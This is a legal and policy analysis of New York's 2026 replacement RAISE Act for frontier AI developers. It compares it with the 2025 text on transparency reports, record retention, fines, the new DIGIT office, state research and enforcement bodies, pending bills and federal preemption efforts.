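Under the replacement bill (New York State Senate, 2026), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For smaller developers, the report is a short product description that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it.

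A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model

The developer may put all this in the longer document, often called a system card or model card, that many companies already publish with a new model. This gives the public more than the 2025 text did, since that text never required a company to publish any test result. But a summary need not include prompts, settings, numbers of attempts or grading rules. The three reports that Reed and colleagues studied would probably satisfy this part of the 2026 text, although none of them gave enough detail to repeat the tests. The third item also doesn't require outside testing, and a company that used no outside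 evaluators could just report that.

The only records the 2026 text requires developers to keep are the passages they redact from frameworks and transparency reports, which they must keep for five years. The text does not specify when the five years begin. The date of publication seems the most natural choice, because the duty arises when a developer publishes a redacted document. Developers need not keep details they never put in the document, because those are not redactions.

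The table compares what the 2025 text would have required with what the 2026 text requires for a hypothetical model. A company releases the model on 1 March 2027 and withdraws it completely, including from its own use, on 1 March 2029.

| Material | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Keep until 1 March 2034 | No duty to keep them |
| Full protocol or framework | Keep until at least 1 March 2034 | Keep only redacted passages, for five years from an unstated start |
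| Redacted parts of the transparency report | No such report | Keep for five years from an unstated start; until 1 March 2032 if the period runs from publication at release |

The second row includes the words "at least" because the 2025 text worded the two requirements slightly differently. A developer had to keep test records while "the" frontier model was deployed, but had to keep the full protocol while "a" frontier model was deployed. A company that always had some frontier model deployed might therefore have had to keep its old protocols indefinitely.

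The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to New York's 2025 text on this point. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. If the model in the example went on sale in Europe on the same day, the description would have to be kept until at least March 2037. The EU's AI Office can ask to see the description, whereas New York's clause on test records gave no official that right.

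## Enforcement and the powers of the new state office

Compared with the 2025 text, the 2026 text lowers the fines, allows them for fewer kinds of breach, and adds an office, DIGIT, with the power to make rules. How DIGIT uses that power will largely determine how much officials see of companies' frameworks and tests.

### Fines in each version

The first print of the bill, from March 2025, appears to have capped fines at a share of what the company spent on computing to train the model, 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The later 2025 text had fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million and also let the attorney general seek injunctions and declarations from a court, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The limits are the same under both texts for a model that cost $200 million to train. For a $1 billion model, the percentages would have allowed fines of up to $50 million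 and $150 million.

The 2026 text cuts the limits to $1 million and $3 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, those are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) questions whether such sums will deter companies with much higher revenues. The text doesn't explain how to count violations. Its registration section charges by the day but its main penalty clause does not, so a framework that stays unpublished for three months is probably one violation rather than ninety.

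The 2025 penalties applied to a breach of any of the law's duties. Under the 2026 text, as printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the attorney general can seek a fine only when a large frontier developer does one of four things:

1. fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework
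3. fails to report a critical safety incident
4. fails to comply with its own framework

Failing to retain information is not on the list. If a developer deletes its redacted passages after one year instead of the required five, its website still has a document that covers the required topics. The attorney general could argue that the document is no longer "compliant" once nobody can check its redactions, but that reading seems strained because the duty to retain comes after publication.

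The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even if they fail to publish a transparency report, fail to report an incident or make a false statement about catastrophic risk.

The fourth item could partly make up for the loss of the test-record duty. Suppose a large developer's framework promises to keep full records of its biological tests for five years after it withdraws a model. If the company deletes them after two years, it has broken its own framework and can be fined, even though the 2026 text does not require it to keep the records. The text allows a good-faith defense for making a false statement but not for breaking a framework.

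The weakness is that the company writes the promise and can withdraw it by revising the framework. The risk of a fine also gives its lawyers a reason to remove specific promises, which would add to the weakening Zhu found in past revisions.

| What the company does | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A large company deletes its test records a year after release | Fine of up to $10 million | No fine, unless its framework promised to keep them |
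| A large company deletes the redacted passages after a year | Fine of up to $10 million | Breach, but no fine in the penalty clause |
| A large company refuses officials' request for the fuller protocol | Fine of up to $10 million | No such duty |
| A start-up with little revenue publishes no transparency report | No such duty | Breach, but no fine in the penalty clause |

The amounts in the table are for a first violation, and the first two rows assume that the model is still in use.

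### DIGIT and its registration portal

The statute never uses the name DIGIT. It refers to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent. Alston & Bird point out that the department's authority over AI developers extends beyond those in finance.

Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026. He is Marc Gilman, the deputy director, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

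The registration statement a developer files with the office identifies the company but includes very little about its models. A developer must give its business names, its addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years, while a listed company must list only holders of 50% or more. The contacts are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from officials, but the section does not require anyone to answer those inquiries. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

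The companies also pay "pro rata shares" of the office's operating costs. The text doesn't specify whether these shares are equal or depend on something such as revenue. If they were equal, and the office cost $8 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $800,000.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing and paying. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 a year. For late payment, the section adds only the amount owed. The attorney general might also argue that a registration statement is a document the law requires a company to transmit, which would expose the company to the $1 million penalty. When Chip Dispatch's article appeared, the state had not explained what it would do about companies that fail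 to register, and a spokesperson had declined to give specifics.

DIGIT also receives incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, and must consider passing them to the attorney general. From January 2028, it must produce an annual report with anonymized information on incidents and any recommended changes to the law. The 2026 text gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company or subpoena documents.

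### The research center at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus. Chip Dispatch reports that the center will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. According to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*, the center plans to have more than 80 researchers, who will use Empire AI, a computing consortium that the 2026 text exempts from its rules.

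Accounts of its funding differ. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, mentions a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, while Chip Dispatch reports $55 million in donations and capital funding. The larger figure may include the smaller one.

The center could give DIGIT the technical staff it would otherwise lack. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results. The center could run such tests on released models without special legal power. But the 2026 text does not entitle it to a company's redacted passages, unreleased models or internal test results. In the earlier example of the ten laboratory tasks, the center's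 biologists could criticize the published description of the trial, but they would have to ask the company for the list of tasks.

### The attorney general's new unit and the power to demand documents

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also enforce state laws on chatbots and intimate images and lend technical expertise to other investigations. Its head is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring.

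The unit can easily spot a missing framework, but not a broken promise about internal testing. It may learn of such violations through the office's whistleblower portal for technology workers, which Spangler reports the office publicized in September.

The attorney general can probably obtain redacted passages and test results under older laws. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and it counts conduct that affects more than one person as repeated. It lets the attorney general issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction. The 2026 text of the RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could also use Section 63(12) to seek some of the court orders that the act's penalty clause omits.

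New York's newer FAIR Business Practices Act also lets the attorney general, but not private plaintiffs, sue over unfair or abusive conduct, as Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains. It ends a state court rule that limited such cases to acts that were "consumer-oriented" or affected the wider public. The attorney general might therefore be able to act against a small developer that misled business customers about a model's safety, although the RAISE Act sets no fine for that.

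Investigations and subpoenas are a poor substitute for the access clause in the 2025 text, which let officials ask for the fuller protocol without suspecting wrongdoing. An investigation needs a legal basis, and the company can go to court to narrow a subpoena. A subpoena also reaches only documents that still exist, so without a duty to keep test records, a company that routinely deletes them before any investigation is expected may have nothing to hand over.

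### Could DIGIT bring the old duties back?

Section 1429 of the 2026 text lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

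The last example is the best argument that DIGIT could require unredacted frameworks. Companies must already put the public version on their websites, so requiring them to submit the same version would achieve almost nothing. The redaction clause also applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section" (the section on frameworks and transparency reports). Sending a document privately to the office under a separate rule is not publishing it, so the right to redact arguably would not apply.

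Companies could reasonably reply that "may consider" is weaker than "may adopt" and that the examples never mention unredacted copies. The legislature had also just repealed a clause that gave officials nearly the whole protocol, and a court might doubt that legislators meant to let an office restore that access by rule. New York's highest court took a strict view of agency power in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had set the policy itself after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on the subject.

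The 2026 text exempts some material from the state's freedom of information law, but not frameworks. To withhold frameworks, the office would have to rely on that law's general protection for trade secrets, which may not satisfy companies.

A general duty to keep test records would probably have a much worse chance in court than a rule on unredacted frameworks, which would probably have a fair one. Section 1429 mentions reporting and publication, but not record-keeping. DIGIT could argue that a rule would "implement" the existing duty to publish transparency reports, because it needs the records to check whether the summaries in them are accurate. Or it could require a confidential report on each test with enough detail to repeat it, which a company could not write without first recording the details. But the legislature removed the test-record duty too, and none of the examples in Section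 1429 resembles it.

The penalties would differ in the same way. A company that refused to send in a framework under a valid rule could arguably be fined for failing to "transmit a compliant document", but breaking a record-keeping rule is not one of the four things that lead to a fine.

The November reports on the law's rollout by EconoTimes, StateScoop and Chip Dispatch do not mention a proposed rule on either duty, though this is only weak evidence that none exists. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule at least 60 days before adopting it. DIGIT therefore could not restore either duty by rule by the time the law takes effect on 1 January, unless it had already published a proposal by early November or uses emergency procedures.

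### State bills that would go further

Gounardes introduced two relevant bills on 15 May 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers, academics and civil society, and review the standards every year.

S10456 would restore some control over the substance of frameworks, which disappeared when the words "reasonable protections" were removed. The 2026 text does not instruct the department to set standards for model safety, although Alston & Bird already describe that as its job. S10456 would add the instruction. The bill does not mention test records or redactions, but DIGIT could require every framework to include a promise to keep test records. A company could then be punished for breaking that promise,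 and could no longer drop it by revising its framework.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require each large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier every year and show it the unredacted versions of everything the law makes the company publish. The verifier would assess whether the company had followed its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. DIGIT and the attorney general could read the verifier's full report on request, but the bill does not give them the unredacted documents. Until 2029 the company could choose any verifier with no financial tie to it, and after that it could choose only one accredited by DIGIT.

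Both bills were still in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in the summer. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral in May. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

The same applies to the late-October proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0, which includes the plan for state-licensed examiners described earlier. StateScoop reports that it would also let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, and let DIGIT limit the computing power that companies use for training. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including some rich start-ups that don't meet the revenue test.

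### Federal efforts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so the RAISE Act's requirements stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. StateScoop overstates the order by describing it as a ban on states enforcing their AI laws. If a court strikes down part of the 2026 text, a severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

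The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in mid-November, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. New York's framework duty seems clearly covered. Companies might still have to publish similar documents, because the draft borrows many safety provisions from the state laws. But DIGIT's power to add requirements would have little effect during those three years, and a test-record duty adopted under it would probably be overridden too.

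The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026, would set national rules on transparency, incident reports and independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors present uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, which suggests that they want federal rules to replace state ones. That might strengthen outside checks on testing, since New York's 2026 text requires no audit.

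The 2026 text defers to federal rules only on incident reporting. DIGIT may let companies meet that duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, provided they send the state copies of their reports. The text has no similar provision for frameworks or transparency reports, so without preemption a company would have to satisfy New York and any new federal law separately.
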